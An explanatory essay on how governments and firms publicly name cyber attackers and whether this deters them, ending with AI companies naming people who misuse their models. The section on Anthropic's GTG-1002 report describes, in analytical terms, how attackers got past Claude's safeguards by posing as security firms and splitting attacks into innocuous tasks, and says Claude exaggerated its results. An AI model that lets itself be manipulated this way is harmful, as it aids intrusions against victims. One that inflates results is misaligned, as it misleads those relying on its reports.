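# Publicly naming cyber attackers as a model for responding to AI misuse

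## What public attribution is and how states do it

Public attribution is an open statement by a government or a company that a named state, group or person carried out a cyber operation. Governments long kept such findings to themselves or raised them privately. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and since then the United States and its allies have regularly named attackers in technical warnings, diplomatic statements, criminal charges and sanctions lists. They hope to help defenders, make attacks less worthwhile and establish norms, which are shared expectations, legally binding or not, about how states should behave. Naming and shaming is public attribution that works by damaging reputations. The practice has recently spread to artificial intelligence. AI companies publish accounts of people who misuse their models,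 and a September 2026 advisory dealt with the copying of the models themselves.

### Three questions inside "who did it?"

Investigators first try to identify the machines and people behind an intrusion, which is called technical attribution. They generally start with indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an internet address, a malicious file or a domain name. Analysts compare these with traces from earlier intrusions. If the same server or code keeps appearing, they treat the intrusions as the work of one group. They then look for a mistake that links the group to a real person, such as an email address used to register a domain. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that after hackers tried to get into NASA in 2019 through a flaw in remote-access software, investigators traced the internet addresses to locations and email accounts in China. Analysts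 can be more certain of some findings than others. They may be sure that one team carried out ten intrusions but have little idea who pays it.

A government that has concluded who was behind an attack must then make a political choice about whether to publish its conclusion. Naming the attacker can mark the conduct as unacceptable, discourage a repeat and warn others, but it can also reveal how the government's spies found out and provoke the state it names (Rupp and Paulus, *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, 2023). A government can also confront the other state privately, and often does so before going public. Two years before the 2014 charges, two senior US officials met their counterparts in Beijing and presented proof that the Chinese army was hacking American companies (Keitner, *Attribution by Indictment*, 2019).

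Legal responsibility is a separate matter, usually judged by the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army, and for what people outside the government do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Judges have disagreed about how much control is required. In 1986, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, while the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia settled in 1999 for "overall control" of an organised armed group. A finding of responsibility entitles the injured state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise breach its own obligations. Governments seldom announce such a finding. They usually describe hackers as "state-sponsored"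 or "linked" to a state, and neither term has a fixed legal meaning.

### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

The mildest form is the technical advisory. Cyber-security, intelligence and police agencies issue it, often jointly, to describe an operation so that defenders can find and block it. No legal standard of proof applies; the agencies rely on their own judgement. The accused lose the use of tools and hiding places that the advisory exposes. Three US agencies published 36 pages about the hacking group QTFY in August 2026. About twenty of those pages list file signatures, addresses and other indicators, and every defender who loads them makes part of the group's equipment useless. An advisory can do this without naming the attacker, though agencies often give a name.

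The next form is a government statement, usually from a foreign ministry but sometimes from a head of government. It too has no fixed standard of proof, and officials can hedge it with words such as "likely". The accused loses reputation and diplomatic goodwill, but outsiders have to take the statement on trust. When the FBI announced in December 2014 that North Korea was behind the attack on Sony Pictures, and President Obama repeated the finding, many people doubted it and offered other theories. Keitner thinks the doubts ended only in 2018, when US prosecutors charged a named member of the hacking team.

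Allies can add their names in a joint statement, which makes it harder for the accused state to dismiss the matter as a quarrel with the United States. However, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, since a government may sign based on a partner's intelligence without having any of its own.

An indictment is a formal criminal charge, and most people indicted in American cyber cases live beyond the reach of US police. A grand jury must find probable cause, and Justice Department rules go further by requiring prosecutors to believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to win a conviction and keep it on appeal. That is why, as Keitner points out, indictments carry none of the qualifiers that intelligence assessments do. The accused face arrest if they travel to a country that would hand them over, and they permanently lose their anonymity.

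Prosecutors can also ask a judge for a warrant to seize domain names that hackers depend on, which requires only probable cause. An FBI agent seeking such a warrant in an earlier case wrote that the affidavit was "intended to show merely that there is sufficient probable cause". The Justice Department (2024) notes at the end of some announcements that seizure affidavits and indictments are "merely allegations". If the hackers never appear in court, nobody tests those allegations further.

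Sanctions do the most financial damage. Under an executive order of April 2015, the US Treasury can impose blocking sanctions on foreign hackers and their backers, which freeze their property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury doesn't need a trial. Officials need only assemble a file, which may include classified material, that gives them reason to believe the party meets the order's criteria, and judges who review a listing defer heavily to the Treasury. In the European Union, member governments must agree to sanctions unanimously, and a listed party can sue in the Union's General Court. The Union sanctioned Chinese and Iranian entities for cyberattacks in March 2026, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (March 2026)* (2026).

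A more severe penalty therefore does not necessarily require stronger evidence. A company can lose its access to the dollar on evidence that a prosecutor might consider too weak for a jury. Keitner adds that sanctions are more likely than charges against individuals to put pressure on a regime, but they also disrupt the United States' own trade.

### The indictment of May 2014

An indictment can include details that a diplomatic statement does not, as in the case that started the American practice. A grand jury in western Pennsylvania charged five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Third Department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with computer hacking and economic espionage. Each man faced 31 counts. The 56-page indictment ended with an exhibit for each defendant, containing his photograph and a list of his known aliases. The Justice Department printed the photographs on "wanted"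 posters.

The indictment included fairly little technical evidence. Keitner cites the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who found it "exceptionally detailed" about the conduct but thought it gave little explanation of how investigators had tied that conduct to these men. They still thought the detail made the government more believable. Identifying the men as serving officers also simplified the legal question. Serving officers are an organ of the state, so if they were doing their jobs, nobody has to prove that China directed or controlled them.

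The prosecutors can hardly have expected a trial, and Keitner identifies three audiences outside the courtroom. The first was the Chinese authorities and China's hackers, who learned how much the Americans could detect and that they were willing to bring charges. The second was domestic. A co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike said the charges sent a signal to American companies that had thought their government powerless against state-backed hackers. The third was every other government and hacker watching, such as those in Russia. Keitner sorts the purposes of such charges into coercion, deterrence and expression. Coercion means disrupting the hackers by publishing what they do and, where possible, arresting them. Expression means stating a standard of behaviour and shaming those who break it. Beijing called the facts fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.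 It is disputed whether its hackers changed their behaviour.

Charges sometimes lead to arrests. In the same year, US prosecutors charged Su Bin, the owner of a Chinese aviation technology company, with stealing sensitive data. Canadian police arrested him, and he eventually pleaded guilty. The first court papers described his partners only as "affiliated with multiple organizations and entities" in China. Two years later, when public attribution was better established, a senior Justice Department official called them hackers from the PLA Air Force. By then, how openly officials named the state depended on policy as well as evidence.

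### Who attributes, and how differently

By 2023, Rupp and Paulus had collected 164 cases in which the United States (109), Germany (32), Australia (17) or Japan (6) had publicly tied a malicious cyber operation to another state through official channels. Two thirds of the cases are American, so generalisations about "state practice" rely heavily on what one country does. The list also covers only four allies with similar adversaries. China has made public accusations since 2020, and in June 2023 Russia's security service accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats.

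Even among the four, Rupp and Paulus found limited agreement on how to make public attributions. All four always gave some details of the operation, most often the targets or victims. Some attributions named individuals and the state body they worked for, while others gave only the label of a hacking group, though the trend was towards more precision. Only some mentioned evidence, and in a few a government stated how confident it was in its finding. This is little support for accusations the public is expected to believe, and no international rule requires governments to provide more. One of the eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace that UN members agreed in 2015 says states should consider all relevant information about an incident, but it doesn't specify what they should publish. Proposals for an international attribution body have not produced one.

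The four increasingly acted with others. They joined coordinated announcements, backed another state's attribution with or without an assessment of their own, or endorsed one afterwards. Coordinated announcements had become the most common. A large example is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an August advisory on the hackers often called Salt Typhoon, who had broken into telephone and internet companies around the world. (CISA is the US civilian cyber-defence agency.) Twenty-three agencies from thirteen countries signed it, including three from Germany, two from Japan and others from Finland, Poland and Spain. They accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of operations since at least 2021 and said the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements.

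The agencies also named three Chinese companies, which they described as suppliers to units of the PLA and of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They worded the connection carefully, saying that the operations "have been linked to" the companies. All 23 agencies appear in a single list of "authoring and co-sealing" bodies, so a reader cannot tell which investigated and which lent support. In a CISA press release, officials presented the exercise mainly as help for defenders. Brett Leatherman of the FBI came closer to naming and shaming, saying that such hackers "thrive in the shadows".

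### Security firms as accusers

Private companies made such accusations before prosecutors did. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American firm that companies hire after a break-in, published a report on a group it called APT1 ("advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a patient, well-funded attacker). Mandiant had seen the group steal data from 141 organisations over seven years. It traced the activity to the Shanghai district where Unit 61398 has its building, and concluded that the hackers were the unit. It argued partly by elimination, because the alternative was that another large, well-resourced organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work very close by. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators of the group's activity with the report. Fifteen months later the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit.

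Firms like Mandiant hold evidence that governments often lack, because customers let them into their breached networks. The firms can publish it without exposing an intelligence source, and officials can then cite it. But no court or rule holds them to a standard of proof, and publicity brings them business. Their coverage is also incomplete. When China's foreign ministry rejected a later Mandiant report in 2023, it complained that the industry rarely reports on American hacking, according to AP's *China calls hacking report 'far-fetched,' accuses the U.S. of cyberattacks*. The complaint was self-serving but partly right, because a firm mainly sees what happens to its customers, and one with American government contracts has little reason to look for American operations.

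Each firm also draws its own boundaries around the groups it tracks, so two accusers can use the same name for somewhat different sets of intrusions. The industry had at least five names for activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's, including RedMike and GhostEmperor. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners declined to adopt any of these names and warned that the firms' groupings might not exactly match the agencies' own understanding.

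### QTFY: victims or targets

A US action of August 2026 shows how even a single government can present claims of different strength without separating them. On 26 August the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI announced that they had seized domains behind two hacking tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could exploit them. QTRouter passed traffic through hijacked household devices to hide where an attack came from. The department attributed both tools to QTFY, which it called a state-sponsored group employed by a company in Nanjing. It wrote that seven federal bodies, including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate, were "among the victims" of the group's intrusions.

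Two days later it replaced "victims" with "targets". *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that the FBI affidavit behind the seizures had made clear that "all were targeted but only some were compromised". The more careful account had been public from the start, in the affidavit and in a technical advisory of the same day, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026). (The CNMF is a unit of the US military's Cyber Command.) Together, the two documents support the following.

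| Body the first announcement called a victim | What the affidavit and advisory recorded |
|---|---|
| NASA | Hackers used an exploit in August 2019; the attempt failed because NASA had patched the software |
| US Senate | Hackers scanned for weaknesses in March 2026 and failed to get in |
| Federal Reserve | Hackers used an exploit in August 2019; the advisory gives no outcome |
| Justice Department | Hackers used an exploit in August 2019; the advisory gives no outcome |
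| Department of Energy | A 2018 attempt failed; intrusions at three national laboratories in September 2024 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | A 2020 attempt failed; intrusion at one of its agencies in September 2024 |
| National Institutes of Health | Intrusion in September 2024 |

The evidence supported the word "victim" for three of the seven, and for two of those the break-in was at a subordinate body. The case was still not trivial, since the FBI, NSA and CNMF also alleged that in May 2024 the group had taken data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors. But Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, observes that federal agencies are targeted almost routinely, whereas a breach is a particular event with consequences for the people whose data were inside. The stronger version was already circulating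 by the time of the correction, because Greig had reported on the first day that the hackers used the tools to "breach multiple federal agencies".

The correction did not resolve a second ambiguity. The press release uses the term "state-sponsored", while the advisory uses "China-linked". According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, the Nanjing company had business relationships with units of the Ministry of State Security, and its hackers included former soldiers and also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market. Chinese government personnel in several places appear to have used QTRouter themselves. Greig reported that, according to the FBI, the group also had customers outside the Chinese government. This is good evidence that the Chinese state buys from the company, but it does not show that an official ordered the scan of the Senate, which is roughly what a lawyer applying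 the "effective control" test would want to know. The case of the five officers in 2014 raised no such difficulty. The more China's agencies rely on contractors, the less the term "state-sponsored" amounts to a finding of state responsibility.

On 8 October, the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized domains behind two tools that they tied to another Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group. This time officials worded their claim more carefully, saying that hackers had used the tools to "scan and, in some cases, hack" networks in the United States and abroad.

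## Whether naming attackers deters them or builds norms

Governments that name hackers hope to deter attacks and to build norms. The arguments for these two effects are different, and naming can achieve one without the other.

### The two arguments

The argument for deterrence has five steps:

1. People who order attacks weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to pay.
2. What they expect to pay depends on how likely the victim is to identify them and how much the victim will then hurt them.
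3. A government that names attackers shows that it can identify them, so future attackers think it more likely that it will identify them too.
4. Naming hurts the attackers by damaging their reputation and exposing their tools, and it prepares the way for sanctions or arrests.
5. For at least some attacks, the added cost is greater than the expected gain.

Few people now doubt that the United States can identify hackers, but the small penalty limits how well naming them deters attacks. A Russian officer who never planned to visit America loses little when a grand jury in Pittsburgh charges him, and his superiors may value the attack far more than his freedom to travel.

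The argument from norms is that a rule lapses if nobody objects when a state breaks it. A government that condemns an attack tells other states what conduct it considers unacceptable. If others join in, the accused state loses standing with states whose approval it may want. As similar accusations accumulate, the conduct becomes more damaging even to a state that never admits anything. Silence can weaken the rule. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, note that in international law a state's failure to object over time can count as evidence that it accepts a practice. They add that criminal charges describe particular acts, whereas agreements on norms tend to use vague phrases.

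This second argument can hold even if the accused doesn't reform quickly, as long as other states take notice. But accusers need to say what rule the accused has broken, and they seldom do. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, observe that accusations have become more common but have produced little obvious shame. Accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, and carry on as before. Accusers don't invoke international law, which suggests that the law is weak or even irrelevant. Finnemore and Hollis therefore prefer to study "accusation", a broader concept than naming and shaming. According to Hinck and Maurer, they think accusations could help shape customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, but an accusation that never mentions the law is poor evidence of what the accuser believes the law to be.

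### Why more naming may not help

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argue that more attribution is not always better. Attackers who learn they are being watched may change their methods or go quiet, perhaps while an allied agency is still gathering intelligence on them.

Some attackers also welcome the publicity. Egloff and Smeets imagine the Islamic State briefly knocking British government websites offline. An official statement naming the group wouldn't shame it and might lead the public to think it capable of much worse. An accusation could damage the reputation of a state that presents itself as law-abiding, but a state that wants to be known for flouting international rules may gain from one.

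Egloff and Smeets want governments to decide what they are trying to achieve before they name anyone. They cite a Columbia University study of how nine hacking groups reacted to disclosures about them. The study concluded that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" as deterrence. However, the groups paused their operations afterwards, so a government that only wanted to delay them could call the result a success. Disclosure can also help defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it.

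Eichensehr (2020) argues that attribution is more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and prevent conflict when many bodies, both governmental and private, do it. She therefore thinks an international attribution body should add to the present decentralised system, not replace it.

### How one suspect shelters the others

Deterrence is harder when there are several plausible suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically, with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and he knows how much he would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all her evidence. She can make three kinds of mistake: missing a real attack, seeing an attack that never happened, or blaming the wrong party. She benefits from punishing the guilty but is worse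 off if she punishes the innocent, so she retaliates only if she is sure enough of a suspect's guilt.

The attacker compares his gain with the harm retaliation would do him, multiplied by how much attacking raises his chance of suffering it. If the defender would punish him whether or not he attacked, he has no reason to hold back. The defender's confidence in his guilt depends on her evidence and on how often she believes each suspect attacks.

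Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given period A attacks with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and they never both attack. The defender notices every attack, and her evidence points to the true attacker 80% of the time and to the other party 20% of the time. It therefore points to B correctly with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. When the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty is 0.08 / 0.14, or 57%, so a defender who requires better than even odds of guilt will retaliate.

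Now suppose A becomes more aggressive and attacks with probability 0.6. The probability that the evidence wrongly points to B rises to 0.12, so when the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty falls to 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%. The defender no longer retaliates against B, although neither B's behaviour nor the quality of her evidence has changed. B could now attack with probability up to 0.15, compared with 0.075 before A changed its behaviour, without the evidence making B more likely guilty than not.

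If B attacks more, A becomes a little less suspect too. In the model, these effects lead to a single equilibrium where no attacker is less active than before, and often all are more active. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a country can't deter its adversaries one at a time. They criticise the 2018 American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because neglecting other attackers gives those two more cover. Some hackers deliberately seek such cover. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

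Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence. In the example above, evidence that was right 90% of the time would raise the chance of B's guilt to 60%, even if A attacked at the higher rate. In the full model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify the attackers. But two kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In the paper's illustration, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one type of evidence can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce the same evidence as Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure enough that this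 evidence comes from a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating when it sees it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. The extra Saudi attacks then make Iran less sure about the evidence it used to attribute to Israel, and eventually it never retaliates. Israel had been using 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia 50%, but now both use all of them.

The other is seeking more certainty when the evidence is already strong enough to act on. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, although this could be a false alarm. It then discovers code that only North Koreans use, but can find it in only a quarter of their attacks. Investigators are certain when they find the code, but less confident than before when they don't, because a real North Korean attack might have contained it. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of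 retaliation when the code isn't found falls from two thirds to one third, and the probability of a North Korean attack rises from a quarter to a third.

The model deals with retaliation in general and doesn't discuss naming separately, but another of its results seems relevant. Giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because when she is unsure she may use it instead of a stronger one. Naming is among the mildest weapons, so it could weaken deterrence if it replaced sanctions, but probably not if the alternative was silence. The model also assumes that retaliation hurts the attacker, but critics doubt that naming does.

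### China after the 2014 indictment

The best evidence for deterrence comes from China. In the summer of 2015, a year after the indictment of the five army officers, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese people and companies over hacking. President Xi Jinping was about to make his first state visit to Washington. Hechler (2021), in *What Is the Point of These Nation-State Indictments?*, writes that Xi wanted nothing to spoil the visit and sent a delegation ahead to negotiate. On 25 September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying. G20 leaders made the same commitment two months later.

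Chinese intrusions did fall. The main figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, a security firm that by then owned Mandiant. FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

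The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The timing fits the indictment better. According to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and by then FireEye's chief executive, credited his firm's 2013 report, the indictment and the threat of sanctions, though he had an obvious interest in that explanation. The arrest of Su Bin in Canada, a month after the indictment, may also have mattered. Hinck and Maurer cite John Carlin, a former senior Justice Department official, who thought it had a large effect on Chinese thinking.

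Xi's domestic reforms may also explain the decline. He was already cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and he was bringing the army's hackers under central control. FireEye listed these reforms among the likely causes, alongside public exposure and American pressure. The formal reorganisation of the army came only at the end of 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign was under way by early 2013. These causes may be connected. Keitner cites a 2016 article by the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, who argued that American attribution had helped Xi's campaigns for central control and against corruption.

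The figures may also exaggerate the change. FireEye, like other security firms, could see only some intrusions, and it described the remaining activity as more focused and calculated, so it may have missed some of the more careful ones. Some of the hacking also moved elsewhere. Fortune reported that FireEye and other firms had seen Chinese groups spy more on political and military targets in countries such as Russia, Japan and South Korea. Most plausibly, American pressure, including the indictment, helped persuade a leader who also had his own reasons to rein in his hackers.

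By early 2018, researchers in the United States were reporting that Chinese hacking for trade secrets had increased again. Some thought this was because the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, a shift the press had reported as early as November 2015. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two of the ministry's officers over a 12-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Two US cabinet members accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, and twelve allied governments publicly condemned its behaviour.

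The pressure of 2014 and 2015 deterred China for about three years at most. The case that it built norms is slightly stronger. China had made no such promise in 2014, but by 2018 it had, and other governments were willing to criticise it for breaking its word. But Hinck and Maurer conclude that the threat of further charges "clearly proved insufficient" to make China comply.

### What criminal charges achieved

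Hinck and Maurer counted 24 sets of US charges, unsealed between 2014 and mid-2019, that alleged or suggested a foreign state's involvement in hacking or online influence operations. The charges covered 93 people. Seven sets concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea.

Police had arrested only 6% of the people charged. The hackers whose arrests Hinck and Maurer describe were contractors or freelancers, not serving military or intelligence officers. Canada, for example, handed over Karim Baratov, a criminal hacker who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. An Iranian arrested in Turkey pleaded guilty to stealing from an engineering company, but Obama pardoned him during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

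Hinck and Maurer judged that the charges did not seem to hurt adversaries enough to make them stop, but defended the practice because it serves other purposes. Some charges settle doubts about an earlier attribution, as in the Sony case. The 2016 charges against Iranians who had overwhelmed American banks' websites were largely a response to the banks' demands for public action. Charges also give police a legal basis for seizing equipment, and they may discourage freelancers, who can refuse to work for a state more easily than an officer can. Hinck and Maurer compare bringing charges to policing organised crime, which reduces what criminals gain without ending crime. That standard is reasonable but much lower than deterrence.

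Some hackers may be easier to deter than others. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines "bare" indictments, where the United States has little prospect of bringing the accused to trial. Based on case studies from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, it finds that such charges tend to deter people who seek status, because being labelled a criminal denies them that status. The charges also tend to deter thrill-seekers, though less directly, but not people who hack for profit. By the dissertation's own account, nobody has rigorously proved that indictments reduce attacks. Its categories are also hard to apply to governments. China's campaign was largely about commercial gain, yet it is the best example of a decline in attacks. The finding fits that case only if Xi's wish for a successful state visit mattered more than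 the profits from theft.

### Goldsmith's criticism

In October 2020, the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over attacks that included NotPetya, malicious software that caused about $10 billion in damage around the world. Goldsmith (2020), in *The Puzzle of the GRU Indictment*, asked why officials were so proud of the charges. The United States had been advertising its ability to identify hackers for six years, he wrote, and "for six years the attacks have grown worse". Attackers already knew that the United States could identify them, and in his view each new indictment showed that it couldn't stop them. He thought this made the country look weak, and that charges without consequences showed that the supposed norms didn't work.

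Attacks might have increased even more without naming, so the increase doesn't prove that naming had no effect. Goldsmith accepted that nobody can know whether the charges deterred Russia at the margins. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, no charges against foreign officials or state agents had led to a prosecution, though he overlooked Baratov. His main argument, which is hard to answer, is that once everyone knows a government can identify hackers, demonstrating it again adds little to deterrence unless the penalties also grow.

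In reply, Hechler pointed to China. A 2014 *Wall Street Journal* editorial had said that indicting the five officers would be "no deterrent at all", and he thought the 2015 agreement had proved it wrong. He also argued that indictments supply evidence that other governments can use. When the United States and many of its allies blamed Russia in February 2020 for attacks on the country of Georgia, critics complained that they offered no hard evidence. The GRU indictment provided that evidence eight months later.

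Third, Hechler argued that investigators learn to work together across borders. In his best example, a Georgian court convicted the ringleader and two other members of a criminal gang, with an FBI agent testifying by video. But as far as investigators could tell, none of the gang worked directly for a state, so the case provides little evidence about deterring governments. Hechler also conceded that no later indictment seemed to have matched the success of the first.

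### China's objections and its own accusations

China has long complained that such accusations rest on weak evidence. On the day Mandiant published its 2013 report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called accusations based on preliminary results "irresponsible and unprofessional", according to FireEye. When China said the 2014 indictment relied on fabricated facts, Attorney General Eric Holder challenged it to come to Pittsburgh and make the prosecutors prove their case. The complaint is stronger against government statements that offer no evidence than against a detailed indictment.

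China has since made similar accusations. In April 2025, police in the city of Harbin named three people who they said had worked through the US National Security Agency to attack the Asian Winter Games, held there that February. The alleged targets included registration systems. The police did not explain how they had obtained the names (Newsday, 2025), but they offered a reward for information (Ali, 2025, *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games*). The state-owned *China Daily* reported that artificial intelligence had "most likely assisted" the attacks (Cui, 2025, *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*).

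Hinck and Maurer warned in 2020 that other countries might respond to American charges by charging American officials. The Harbin notice resembled an American "wanted" poster but included much less public evidence than an American indictment. The choice of offence is more encouraging for the idea that naming attackers builds norms. The GRU indictment of 2020 covered Russia's attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea, so both Washington and Beijing have now publicly treated hacking an international sports event as a crime.

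## Naming those who use AI to attack or deceive

People, groups and states misuse AI when they use it to do harm. The company that runs the model for them can often see the misuse in its own records, so AI companies have joined governments and security firms in naming attackers. Outsiders usually can't check the companies' evidence.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The best-known accusation came in November 2025, in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002. In the ten days after detecting the activity in mid-September, it banned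 the group's accounts and alerted victims and the authorities.

The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting their attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. Humans picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have found passwords that turned out not to work.

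Anthropic explained what the hackers did much better than it explained how it identified them. It didn't say what connected them to the Chinese state or publish indicators of compromise, whereas Mandiant's report on APT1 had done both. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that some experts wanted Anthropic to share more, such as sample prompts, and that some researchers doubted the campaign had been very effective.

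The hackers' tools don't settle the matter either, because they were mostly free security software that anyone can download, which left little distinctive code to compare with earlier intrusions. Just Security finds the campaign typical of Chinese hacking businesses, which attack many organisations and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers, but adds that Russian criminals or North Korean thieves could have run a similar one. It is also a little strange that a Chinese state group would spy in full view of an American company when it could have run a Chinese model in private, though perhaps Claude was good enough to be worth the risk.

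No government seems to have publicly endorsed the attribution. A congressional hearing discussed the campaign on 17 December, but that isn't an official finding. In September 2026 Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than its original wording, though the change may be only a matter of phrasing. The public evidence that someone used Claude for a large hacking campaign is still much stronger than the evidence that China was behind it.

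### The reports of September 2026

Anthropic was more careful in its next big report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it ties only some of them to states.

| Anthropic's label | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A group that spied on Ukrainian and European targets, with at least one Russian speaker | Consistent with Russian state espionage |
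| GTG-04001 | A Russian speaker producing propaganda in the Central African Republic | Directed by the Russian state |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, including two undergraduates | Described as espionage, but with no named sponsor |
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | No evidence that a government directed it |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | None; they wanted money |
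| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties | None |

The two Russian attributions are the strongest because they don't depend on Anthropic alone. Anthropic matched GTG-20006 to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, targeting hotel guests through the wifi. Anthropic began investigating the Central African case after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian mercenaries, and the project independently confirmed who was involved.

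The Changsha case shows how hard it can be to tell a state's hackers from others. The group scanned foreign government networks and ran a system that collected material an intelligence service would want. But one of the students was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company, and Anthropic says the group directed its hands-on hacking only at victims inside China. The students could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or just building up their skills, so Anthropic was right not to name a sponsor.

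Anthropic named LKM, a private company. A company has more to lose from such an accusation than an intelligence service does, because its customers can leave. No court had tested Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic said it couldn't confirm who had paid for the articles, though some signs pointed to customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Google released its own report two days before Anthropic's. According to *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026), Google found that both state-linked and criminal groups had built AI into their attacks, and that so many now use it that defenders should expect it in future attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. The May edition (2026) drew on Gemini and on work inside breached networks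 by Mandiant, which Google owns. Google therefore has an advantage over Anthropic, because it can sometimes compare what hackers asked a model to do with what happened to a victim.

### What governments and courts did

The US government was publicly identifying those who used AI to deceive before these reports appeared. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian network that used AI to create fake users, many posing as Americans. The department said an editor at the state broadcaster RT had organised the network's development and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led an organisation that used it. The court papers named neither person. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a joint advisory about the network's software the same day.

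On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on two organisations over interference in that year's presidential election. They were a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which the Treasury tied to the GRU. According to the Treasury, the Moscow centre used AI to write disinformation for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, and the GRU helped pay for a server to run the AI tools so that the centre wouldn't depend on foreign hosting companies that might cut it off.

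In these cases AI made the deception easier, but the legal instruments were the same as those used against hackers. A centre with its own AI server may leave no records with a provider, so the government must have learned about it another way, such as from intelligence sources.

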